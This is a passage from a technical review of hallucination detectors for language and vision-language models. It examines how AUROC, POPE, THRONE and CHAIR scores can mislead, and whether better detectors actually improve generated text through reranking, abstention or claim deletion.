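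The length of an answer is a fairly good detector. When the judge supplied the labels and the prompt included examples of the expected format, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers to these questions tend to be longer, so length is a real signal here and not only a side effect of ROUGE. But length is easy to manipulate. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed no facts, raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

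A detector can also look good because most of the examples have the same label. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of hallucination metric on dialogue and question answering. On two dialogue sets with very uneven labels, a pretrained consistency classifier and a measure of similarity to the source both labeled every response a hallucination. Their correct answers therefore overlapped heavily with those of better detectors, and Kulkarni and colleagues call this overlap a mirage.

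Another detector in the study, which its developers had trained on dialogue, had a weighted F1 of 0.74 to 0.83 on three similar dialogue sets but 0.49 on the dialogues in *HaluEval*. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. GPT-4, used as a judge, varied less, scoring 0.66 to 0.84. When Kulkarni and colleagues applied the metrics to text from 37 models, the metrics often gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinate less.

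Part of the disagreement came from abstention. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on the similarity measure but raised the scores GPT-4 gave them. Detection benchmarks also treat abstentions differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave abstentions out. Under the first rule, a detector earns credit for flagging "I don't know", and developers who used that detector as a reward would train the model to guess.

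### How rankings change with the task and model

Li and colleagues offer the broadest test of whether a ranking carries over. They had four models write responses for 17 datasets, and every detector scored the same responses. This removes differences in prompts and sampling that make separate studies hard to compare. The best detector still changed with the task and the model:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
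|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.82 | MIND, 0.78 | SAPLMA, 0.81 | MIND, 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | PRISM, 0.80 | SAPLMA, 0.70 | MIND, 0.79 | MIND, 0.84 |
| Summarisation | PRISM, 0.68 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.70 | MIND, 0.67 | PRISM, 0.67 |
| Code | EigenScore, 0.72 | Self-evaluation, 0.77 | Self-evaluation, 0.65 | SEP, 0.69 |

Some detectors lead others by very little. On code with Llama-3.2-3B, self-evaluation, which prompts the model to judge whether its own output is true, beats EigenScore by 0.0001. But a detector's score can vary widely between models. SEP, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, scores 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.65 with Qwen3-8B.

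Detectors did worst on summarisation, where none scored above 0.70 on any model, while SAPLMA reached 0.93 at detecting whether a model had called a software tool correctly. Summaries are among the longer, more open-ended outputs in the collection, so a high average across all tasks could overstate how well detectors work on free-form text.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better detector. On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that use only output probabilities averaged 0.665, slightly above the 0.659 for methods that read internal states. Scores also depend on the test setup. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy on question answering, well below the figures in *The Illusion of Progress*, but they used different datasets and drew five samples instead of ten.

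The supervised probes had an advantage in this comparison because Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test portions, so a probe could learn from labelled examples of the task it was tested on. Probes can do worse on tasks they weren't trained on. In the transfer test in *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that benchmark but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five. A probe used with a chatbot that takes requests on any subject would often face such unfamiliar tasks.

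### Which faults break the link to generation

Random labelling mistakes lower every detector's score but do little harm to a comparison. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $a$ the share of "hallucination" labels that are wrong, and $b$ the share of "correct" labels that are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, the expected measured value is

$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

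If 10% of each kind of label is wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82 and one of 0.71 falls to 0.67, so the better detector still scores higher. A small test set can rank two detectors in the wrong order by chance, but it doesn't consistently favour either. These faults add noise, which more data or repeated tests can reduce.

Mistakes that correlate with answer length are more serious, because they reward detectors for a length bias that then affects the generated text. If a system samples ten answers and keeps the one rated safest by a detector biased toward short answers, it will tend to keep short ones. Factual precision may rise while completeness falls, and a detector that scored higher on the benchmark because it was more biased would shorten the text even more.

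A detector can also fail because it relies on cues that identify the writer. A probe may separate human reference answers from ChatGPT's falsehoods very well, but in best-of-n, a single model writes all the candidates. Without that cue, the probe may choose little better than at random. Invented errors in a benchmark cause a similar problem, because the generator may never make them. Such a mismatch can be large. Early entailment models scored well on benchmarks but were not useful for choosing between summaries.

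Even a benchmark with natural errors and perfect labels can reward a detector for spotting hard questions, the problem that Saunders and colleagues avoided by comparing answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, for example, is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of sampled answers that have meaning $c$. This gives one number for each request, which is just what a system needs to decide when to abstain. But if the system wants to choose among ten answers to the same request, all ten share the same $H$, and the score cannot rank them. (The system could pick the most common meaning instead, but the AUROC of $H$ doesn't measure how well that rule works.) The same AUROC can therefore be a good guide to one use of a detector and say nothing about another.

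## Whether models that answer yes/no questions correctly also write fewer falsehoods

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, offer the cleanest test of whether a model that recognises falsehoods also writes fewer of them. Annotators have already labelled the objects in large collections of photographs, so researchers can question a model about a photograph, ask the model to describe it, and check both against the same labels. In a comparison of 11 models, scores on the questions and the descriptions were only weakly related. Text models appear to show a much closer link, but that evidence is harder to interpret.

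### Counting invented objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The questions cover 500 photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not.

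The absent objects are random, popular (the most common in the collection) or adversarial (those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph). The choice matters because models tend to hallucinate common objects. In four of the models that Li, Du and colleagues tested, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in COCO. InstructBLIP, the best model in the study, was 88.7% accurate with random objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones.

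POPE's main score is F1, which combines the precision and recall of a model's "yes" answers. Missing a real object lowers recall, and saying an absent one is present lowers precision. Only the second error resembles a hallucination. *SDCD* (Xia, Wang and Li, 2026) reports an F1 of 80.9 for LLaVA-1.5 on the random questions and 77.9 for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Yet the paper's precision and recall figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL, despite its lower F1, said "yes" to only about 1% of the absent objects, compared with about 6% for LLaVA-1.5.

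CHAIR, an older metric, measures free descriptions. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR finds objects by matching words against a list of synonyms, which causes mistakes in long descriptions. For example, it counts "toilet seat" as a chair, and it counts a person when a description says that a fruit display would attract shoppers. CHAIR also does not measure completeness, so a model that named one real object in the entire test and otherwise wrote "A natural scene" would get a perfect score.

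Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, replaced the word matching with language models. Each vision-language model describes 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. Three small language models then read each description and judge whether it implies that each of the 80 kinds of object is present. They answer three wordings of the question, and a judgement counts only if all nine answers agree. From a human check of 165 descriptions, Kaul and colleagues estimate that THRONE makes 4.3% of its judgements wrongly, compared with 8.8% for CHAIR. The score is

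$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the implied objects that are really present and $R$ is the share of the present objects that the description includes. The formula gives more weight to precision, but a model can't get a high score by saying almost nothing. Kaul and colleagues calculate the score separately for each kind of object and average the results, so that common objects don't dominate.

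### A weak correlation across eleven models

Kaul and colleagues compared 11 models, each built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters, which roughly controls for size. The Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on POPE and THRONE was 0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), with 0 meaning no relation.

The THRONE paper also introduces a complete version of POPE, which asks about every kind of object for every photograph, whether or not the object is present. Models' scores on this version had a correlation of 0.4 with their scores on THRONE. The complete version gives much lower scores because most kinds of object are absent from any one photograph. If a model recognises 90% of the objects present and wrongly affirms 10% of those absent, its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are correct) would be 90% on three present and three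 absent objects. On three present and 77 absent objects, it would average 2.7 correct and 7.7 false "yes" answers, a precision of 26%. LLaVA-v1.3 had a precision of 58.0% on POPE and 7.7% on the complete version.

The abstract of *THRONE* calls the two kinds of error "often anti-correlated", but both coefficients are positive. With only 11 models, though, the data fit anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. For a correlation $r$, a standard approximation gives $\operatorname{arctanh} r$ a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.35 for 11 models. The resulting 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 0.7 for the coefficient of 0.2, and roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for the coefficient of 0.4. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the models are versions of one another.

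The case for a negative relation rests on three pairs of models, each an original and its successor. The successors generally did better on POPE but worse on THRONE. THRONE scores fell by 0.6 points for LLaMA-Adapter, 0.3 for MiniGPT and 9.7 for LLaVA, so only LLaVA's drop was large. Kaul and colleagues also ran THRONE on Objects365, a collection of photographs that the models had not trained on, and the apparent trade-off did not recur. The successor to LLaMA-Adapter scored the same as the original, while the newer MiniGPT and LLaVA scored 1.9 and 2.5 points higher than the older ones.

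LLaVA-v1.5 ranked ninth of the 11 models on COCO and second on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the two collections after excluding one outlier, but their published scores give about 0.70 across all 11 models. If the models' ranking depends this much on which photographs they describe, a low correlation between THRONE and POPE may partly reflect noise in THRONE.

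### Whether a model's captions match its answers

Li, Du and colleagues offer evidence for a closer link. They checked whether two models' answers to POPE questions agreed with their own captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445, five of which appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP also answered "yes" about all 664 objects its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of the 1,034 in its captions.

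Captions rarely mention any particular absent object, so counts close to zero, like the zero and five here, would be likely even if a model's answers and captions were unrelated. Going by its CHAIR score, about 2.6% of the objects in InstructBLIP's captions were invented, which would be about 17 of the 664. If the captions covered POPE's 500 photographs, each lacking about 75 of the 80 kinds of object, the model had about 37,500 opportunities to name something absent, and so about a 0.05% chance of naming any given absent object. At that rate, the captions would be expected to mention fewer than one of 1,303 absent objects picked at random. The same calculation gives about three for MiniGPT-4. Popular and adversarial questions would raise these numbers somewhat, but low counts would still be likely.

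The counts of affirmed objects are more informative, although a bias towards "yes" inflates them. The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions, but InstructBLIP answered "yes" to between 55% and 69% of them, depending on the version, and MiniGPT-4 to between 55% and 67%. Most of the objects in their captions were also real, and InstructBLIP affirmed about 94% of real objects in general and MiniGPT-4 about 83%. For objects in their own captions, the rates were 100% and 93%, so the answers and captions agreed more than this baseline would predict. Li, Du and colleagues left the other three models out of the check because those models said "yes" to almost everything. Such a model would affirm almost every object in its captions even if it couldn't see the photograph.

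The most useful figure would be how often a model affirms the objects it has invented. Since InstructBLIP affirmed everything it had mentioned, it must have affirmed its 17 or so inventions too. A bias towards "yes" can't easily explain this, because the model affirmed only 16% of absent objects in the random version and 45% in the adversarial one. For InstructBLIP, the same mistakes seem to appear in both formats. For MiniGPT-4, the counts leave the matter open. Its captions probably contained between 70 and 95 inventions, and 73 of the objects it mentioned did not get a "yes". Those 73 could include nearly all of the inventions or none of them. (It's also unclear why only five mentioned objects got a "no" if 73 did not get a "yes". Answers that contained neither word may account for some of the difference.)

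POPE would not be a good way to rank models by their descriptions even if each model's yes/no answers agreed perfectly with its own descriptions, because models differ in how much they write. Across the five models in the study, the rank correlation between POPE and $\text{CHAIR}_I$ was high, at 0.9 with one caption prompt and 0.7 with another (counting a low CHAIR score as good). However, three of the five had almost the same POPE score because they nearly always answered "yes". InstructBLIP came first on both measures, but with the second prompt its captions were about a twelfth as long as LLaVA's.

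### Changes that move one score more than the other

A stronger test is to alter one model and see whether both scores change. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA with an extra task. Before responding to each request, the model had to list objects that were present in or absent from the photograph, and give the rough location of those present. For many of the absent objects, they chose things that often appear alongside those present, because models are especially likely to invent them.

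| Model and version | THRONE | POPE | Complete POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, original | 66.8 | 86.1 | 69.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, with object lists | 84.1 | 86.7 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.3, original | 76.5 | 73.0 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.3, with object lists | 81.5 | 82.8 | 21.7 |

For LLaVA-v1.5, the change closed about half of the gap to a perfect score on THRONE but only 4% of the gap on POPE, so POPE scores alone would not have shown the large improvement in the descriptions. For the older LLaVA-v1.3, POPE rose more, by 9.8 points compared with 5.0 for THRONE. The original LLaVA-v1.3 affirmed 98% of the real objects on POPE but also a large share of the absent ones, so learning to say "no" raised its POPE score. Which score improves more seems to depend on which fault the model had at the start.

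During the test, the retrained models also had to list objects before each answer or description, so some of the gain may come from this extra step rather than from the training. The extra training labels came from COCO, whose 80 kinds of object are the ones in the test, and from Visual Genome, which labels some of the same photographs. The gains might be smaller for objects that neither collection labels.

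Changes to decoding, the step in which a model turns its word probabilities into text, leave the model's weights untouched. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the original image and on a copy with added noise. Words that remain likely when the model can barely see the image are probably guesses, so the method lowers their scores. SDCD, the method that Xia and colleagues propose, instead cuts the image into squares and shuffles them. Both methods use a rule of the form

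$$\text{new score} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{damaged}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Xia and colleagues tested both methods on LLaVA-1.5, using COCO photographs:

| Decoding | POPE F1, random | POPE F1, adversarial | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9 | 77.1 | 55.6% | 17.3% |
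| VCD | 83.4 | 79.1 | 57.0% | 16.9% |
| SDCD | 84.6 | 80.1 | 18.6% | 6.4% |

VCD raised the POPE scores by about 2 to 2.5 points but barely affected the descriptions. The share with an invented object rose from 55.6% to 57.0%, a difference of seven of the 500 descriptions. SDCD scored only about one point higher than VCD on POPE, yet it cut that share by two-thirds. Part of that cut came from making the descriptions less complete. Their F1 score, which also counts the real objects they include, fell from 72.2 to 70.7. Since a smaller proportion of the objects they mentioned were invented, the descriptions must also have left out more real ones.

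Other tests of VCD gave mixed results. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that VCD barely changed the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an invented object (58.6% to 58.2%) and raised it for MiniGPT-4 (37.2% to 39.6%) and Qwen-VL-Chat (44.8% to 47.4%). On AMBER, a set of 1,004 photographs with fuller labels, VCD reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 11.2% to 8.9% for LLaVA-1.5, but raised it from 6.6% to 7.3% for Qwen2-VL. Xia and colleagues had found that VCD also improved a Qwen-VL model's results on POPE's COCO questions by about two points, so a method that improves yes/no answers can leave descriptions no better or make them slightly worse.

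Some POPE scores are based on a model's descriptions rather than its yes/no answers. Zheng and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe each photograph, then used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the description included the object in the POPE question. With random objects, this gave a precision of 97.5% and a recall of 71.8%. For the same model's direct answers, Xia and colleagues report a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 72.1%. These figures imply that the model named about 2% of the absent objects in its descriptions but affirmed about 6% when asked. With adversarial objects, the rates were about 11% in descriptions and 15% in direct answers. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different decoding settings, but it suggests that a direct question can prompt a false "yes" about an object the model would not have mentioned on its own.

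### Judging and writing answers in text

Open-ended text has no equivalent of COCO's object labels, so comparisons usually rely on question sets. TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has multiple-choice and written forms. Giving both forms to the same models would keep the facts constant while changing the format. The results would still depend on how tempting the false options are, and the written answers are much shorter than a biography or a report.

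Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared models with and without training for step-by-step reasoning, using written answers from one set of questions and judgements from another. The written answers came from TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a similar benchmark for Chinese models. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged the TruthfulQA answers and GPT-4 judged those to HalluQA. For the judgements, the models received questions from *HaluEval* with two candidate answers, one of them a falsehood that ChatGPT had written on request, and had to say which was correct. The table gives the percentages of truthful answers and correct choices:

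| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA, written | HalluQA, written | *HaluEval*, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 59.1 → 51.1 | 70.6 → 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 32.0 → 3.1 | 38.4 → 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 12.2 → 4.6 | 36.7 → 14.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 53.1 → 56.0 | 62.6 → 70.2 |

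Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training makes hallucination much worse. But in the fourth pair, o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The comparison also combines different kinds of training, because the two distilled models in the table learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, not by reinforcement learning.

Within each pair, the written and judged scores rise or fall together, which matters more for the link between judging and writing than the direction of the change. Across the 12 existing models that Li and Ng list, the rank correlation between TruthfulQA and *HaluEval* is 0.97, far above the 0.2 between POPE and THRONE.

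But eight of the 12 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on *HaluEval*. A score of 11.6% on a choice between two answers cannot come from guessing alone. Either the model systematically chooses the false answer or, more probably, it often fails to give a reply that the scoring rule accepts. If the same models also wrote confused or unfinished answers to TruthfulQA, a problem with following instructions would lower both scores and create a correlation that has little to do with recognising the truth. Among the four models that scored above 50%, the rank correlation is 0.4, but four models are too few to support a conclusion.

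Some of the errors were real failures of judgement. Li and Ng examined 200 *HaluEval* questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the failures to incorrect reasoning steps. Bad reasoning could plausibly make written answers less accurate too, which would cause the two scores to correlate. General ability may also contribute, since the models ranged from small distilled ones to the leading commercial ones of the time. Unlike *THRONE*, the study did not restrict its comparison to models of similar size, so the correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that improving only a model's judgement would make its writing more accurate.

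All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. They are useful because they show how much the two kinds of score can differ.

### Why long answers add errors

Part of the difference between short questions and long answers is that long answers contain more claims. If each claim has a chance $e$ of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one falsehood is $1-(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 5%, that chance is 40% for ten claims and 79% for thirty. A model could therefore improve on yes/no questions and still produce more falsehoods per answer because its answers had become longer.

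Longer image descriptions also tend to have a higher error rate per object. When Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions became about 40% longer. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. InstructBLIP's captions stayed about the same length under both prompts, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.5%.

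Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Invented objects tended to appear late in all three models' descriptions. An object's relative position (its place in the text divided by the text's length) separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.71 for each model, without any information about the image.

Zheng and colleagues then reduced what the models had left to describe. In one experiment they cropped photographs to the central third, removing many of the real objects. In another they put two sentences about the photograph into the prompt and asked for other details. In both cases, invented details appeared earlier in the text. They suggest that a model first describes what it can recognise, then fills the remaining space with guesses under pressure to give a complete and fluent answer without repeating itself.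 A yes/no question doesn't create this pressure, because the model can stop after one word.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. The relative position of the inventions doesn't show how many there are, and the cropping experiment used only 50 photographs. The experiments also involved only images. The arithmetic applies equally to a written biography, but only separate tests could show whether a text model also starts guessing when it runs out of known facts.

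Short questions can also miss errors because the tester chooses the subject. Across its three versions, POPE covers at most 12 of COCO's 80 kinds of object for each photograph, while a model writing a description can mention anything. Many of the objects it invents also recur when the prompt changes. Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each photograph and found that, on average, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five responses. A detector that treats agreement between samples as a sign of truth would tend to miss the rest.

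## Using a detector to choose, delete or correct text

Adding a detector to a finished model can make its text more accurate, but the detector with the best benchmark score doesn't always improve accuracy the most. The improvement depends heavily on whether the system uses the detector's scores to choose between outputs, delete claims, correct them or decline to answer.

### Ranking answers across prompts and within them

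Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts. Half are easy, and 90% of the model's candidate answers to them are true. The other half are hard, and only 10% of the candidate answers are true. A detector bases its risk score only on how hard the prompt is, so it gives every answer to a hard prompt the same high score and every answer to an easy prompt the same low score.

Hard prompts account for 90% of the false answers, and easy prompts for 90% of the true ones. A random false answer therefore outscores a random true one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90.

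This detector does not improve best-of-n selection because it gives all the candidates for a prompt the same score. The system therefore picks one at random and is still wrong half the time. If the system instead declines to answer the hard prompts, the error rate among its answers falls from 50% to 10%, but it answers only half as many prompts.

A second detector has the opposite strengths. It scores each false answer slightly above every true answer to the same prompt, but adds a large random amount to all the scores for that prompt. This makes comparisons between prompts close to random, so its AUROC over the whole set is about 0.50. With five candidates per prompt, choosing the one with the lowest score still gives a true answer whenever there is one. At least one candidate is true almost always for easy prompts and 41% of the time for hard ones, so errors fall from 50% to about 30%.

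| What the detector recognises | AUROC over all prompts | AUROC within a prompt | Errors with best-of-five | Errors after declining the riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts are hard | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 10% |
| Which answers to a prompt are false | about 0.50 | 1.00 | about 30% | about 50% |

Nearly all the pairs of answers behind an AUROC come from different prompts. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt, then

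$$A = w\,A_{\text{same prompt}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different prompts}}$$

When every prompt has the same number of answers, $w$ is at most one divided by the number of prompts, or 0.001 here. On a benchmark with one answer per prompt, $w$ is zero, and the AUROC gives no direct evidence of how well the detector chooses between answers to the same prompt.

A milder form of this effect appears in *Grounding Probes*, which tests a probe on three tasks. The probe's AUROC is 0.880 on turning structured data into text, 0.858 on question answering and 0.838 on summarisation, but 0.894 on all three together. The combined score can be higher than all three only if the probe ranks pairs from different tasks better than pairs from the same task. Part of that score must therefore come from differences between the tasks, which don't help in choosing between two summaries of one article. Blending the probe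 with LettuceDetect-large, an existing detector, raises AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large alone to 0.924, but part of that gain may also come from differences between the tasks.

Each use of a detector therefore needs its own measure. For best-of-n, the useful measure is how often the detector picks a true answer from several answers to the same prompt. For abstention, it is the error rate among the answers the model still gives, measured at each share of questions answered. For deletion, it is how many false and true claims the detector would remove at the chosen threshold, from text with a realistic share of false claims.

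### Five entailment models and one summariser

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, ran an early test of whether a better detector improves a fixed generator's output. They kept one summariser and swapped five entailment models. The summariser produced several candidate summaries of each news article, and the entailment model picked one. A summary $S$ of a document $D$ received the score

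$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the summary's sentences and $N(d, s_j)$ is the model's probability that the document sentence $d$ entails $s_j$. Each summary sentence needs support from only one document sentence, but all of them count towards the average.

For the validation test, Falke and colleagues sampled five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles and had crowd workers label all 1,000. A summary counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles.

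| Entailment model | Benchmark accuracy | Incorrect summaries after reranking | Change in points | Wrong choices in sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | +9.3 | 42.6% |
| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | −2.8 | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MultiNLI) | 38.3% | −3.8 | 41.3% |
| SSE | 73.7% (MultiNLI) | 45.8% | +3.7 | 37.3% |
| BERT | 83.6% (MultiNLI) | 28.0% | −14.1 | 35.9% |

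DA was right on 86.4% of its benchmark, but using it to rerank summaries made the chosen summaries worse. It did no better than picking at random, which gave 50.7% incorrect summaries. Random picks were worse than the summariser's own choices because the summariser's ranking contained some information about accuracy. Reranking discards that information, so a detector helps only if it chooses better than the summariser.

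The models' accuracies were measured on two benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, and only those measured on the same benchmark can be compared, which leaves four comparisons. In three of them, the more accurate model also chose better summaries. In the fourth, SSE was 3.4 points more accurate than InferSent but left eight more of the 107 articles with an incorrect summary.

BERT clearly outperformed the other two MultiNLI models and was the only one of the five models to bring a large improvement. It replaced 25 incorrect summaries with correct ones and did the reverse 10 times. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. 30 of the 107 articles still ended up with an incorrect summary, though all 30 had a correct one among their candidates.

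Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 articles sampled from the test set. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 summaries improved and 14 made worse. If reranking made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 69% of the time, so this result doesn't show that reranking either helped or did harm. The fine-tuned BERT model, the most promising detector, wasn't available for this test. The larger pool may also have made the task harder, since 100 candidates offer more chances for a false summary to get a high score.

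The last column of the table comes from a simpler test with 373 items. Each pairs a correct summary sentence with an incorrect one for the same article sentence, and the entailment model has to score the correct one higher. Like best-of-n, this compares candidates for the same source. Within both SNLI and MultiNLI, the models rank in the same order on this test as they do by benchmark accuracy, but the gaps between them differ in size. BERT was ten points more accurate than SSE on MultiNLI but chose correctly in only about five more of the 373 pairs. Results on the pairs also didn't fully predict performance on full summaries, since ESIM did best on the pairs but was well behind BERT at reranking.

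Some of the failures were obvious to a reader. One article said a house built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to a summary sentence that said the house was built for inspection. Falke and colleagues suggest that entailment models rely too much on shared words. Crowd workers chose wrongly on 16.1% of the pairs, about half the error rate of the best model.

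### Benchmark progress during training

Comparisons between different models leave open whether the benchmark score or some other difference explains the results. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, instead tracked individual models through training. An ELECTRA-based model's accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily as it trained on that dataset, but its accuracy on the 373 pairs fluctuated. When its accuracy on the pairs peaked, it beat every version of the detector that Goyal and Durrett proposed. A developer who chose the version with the highest MultiNLI accuracy would have missed that peak.

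Sampling noise could explain some of these swings, because an accuracy of 80% on 373 pairs has a standard error of about two points. Differences between training runs can be larger. The BERT model that Goyal and Durrett fine-tuned on MultiNLI chose correctly on 72.3% of the pairs, compared with 64.1% for the BERT model of Falke and colleagues.

Goyal and Durrett's detector scores each grammatical link in a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and averages the scores. They trained it on a paraphrasing model's output, using links in good paraphrases as correct examples and new links in the worst outputs as errors. The detector was right on 83.6% of the pairs, close to the 83.9% for people. The ELECTRA model trained on MultiNLI was right on 82.0%, only six pairs fewer than the detector.

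The lead was larger when both approaches had the same amount of training data. Each learned from 42,000 examples based on MultiNLI, though not the same ones. Judging individual links scored 78.5%, compared with 68.8% for judging whole sentences. Goyal and Durrett also created errors by swapping words at random. A detector trained on these errors was 98.5% accurate on others of the same kind but only 71.6% accurate on errors derived from the paraphrasing model, which supports the earlier concern about invented errors in benchmarks.

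### Newer scorers and the gap to an oracle

Later systems combine several signals. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a form of best-of-n, picks the candidate that agrees most, on average, with other samples from the same model. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) added a check against the source article. The system samples 16 candidate summaries and 64 more to compare them with. It measures agreement between summaries with MENLI, an entailment-based metric, and consistency with the article using either FENICE or FIZZ, which split a summary into small facts and check each one.

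Soetedjo and colleagues swapped the scorers while keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. These are average results for three summarisers on CNN/DailyMail, the collection of news articles that Falke and colleagues also used, with random sampling of candidates:

| How the system chose a summary | FIZZ score | MENLI entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.4 | 4.5 |
| FENICE alone | 55.8 | 6.0 |
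| 25% FENICE, 75% agreement | 52.4 | 10.4 |
| Agreement alone | 47.3 | 11.3 |
| Oracle | 84.2 | 23.8 |

All three methods beat the baseline, but the two judges rank them in opposite orders. FIZZ works much like FENICE, and the system already used MENLI to measure agreement. Each judge gives higher scores to the scorer it most resembles, so we can't tell from the table which scorer leads to the most accurate summaries.

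The oracle picks the candidate that the judge itself scores highest. On both metrics, the best practical method achieved only a little over a third of the oracle's improvement over the baseline. The candidates may therefore include much better summaries than any of the scorers can identify. But the oracle also benefits from the judge's mistakes, so the gap in real accuracy is probably smaller.

Human ratings changed much less than the automatic scores. Crowd workers rated summaries of 50 articles for factuality on a scale from 1 to 5. The baseline scored 4.79, the combination with FENICE 4.87, the combination with FIZZ 4.77 and agreement alone 4.74. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement. The summaries were generated with a different decoding method, beam search, for which the automatic evidence was also weaker. With beam search, the combination with FENICE lowered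 the average FIZZ score across the three summarisers from 68.4 to 65.9. Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that their method improves factuality in both human and automatic evaluations, but differences of less than a tenth of a point in the human ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Deleting flagged claims

Deletion needs only one draft, but its value depends heavily on how common falsehoods are. Suppose a detector has 85% precision and 56% recall on text where 30 of every 100 claims are false. Deleting every flagged claim removes about 17 false claims and 3 true ones. About 13 of the remaining 80 claims are false, so the false share falls from 30% to 16.5%.

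When the text is more accurate, a larger share of the same detector's deletions are mistakes. Three wrongly flagged claims out of 70 true ones is a false positive rate of about 4.2%. If that rate and the recall stay the same but only 5 claims in 100 are false, the system removes 2.8 false claims and 4.0 true ones. The share of false claims in the text still falls from 5% to 2.4%, but more than half of the deleted claims are true.

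If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the detector's precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

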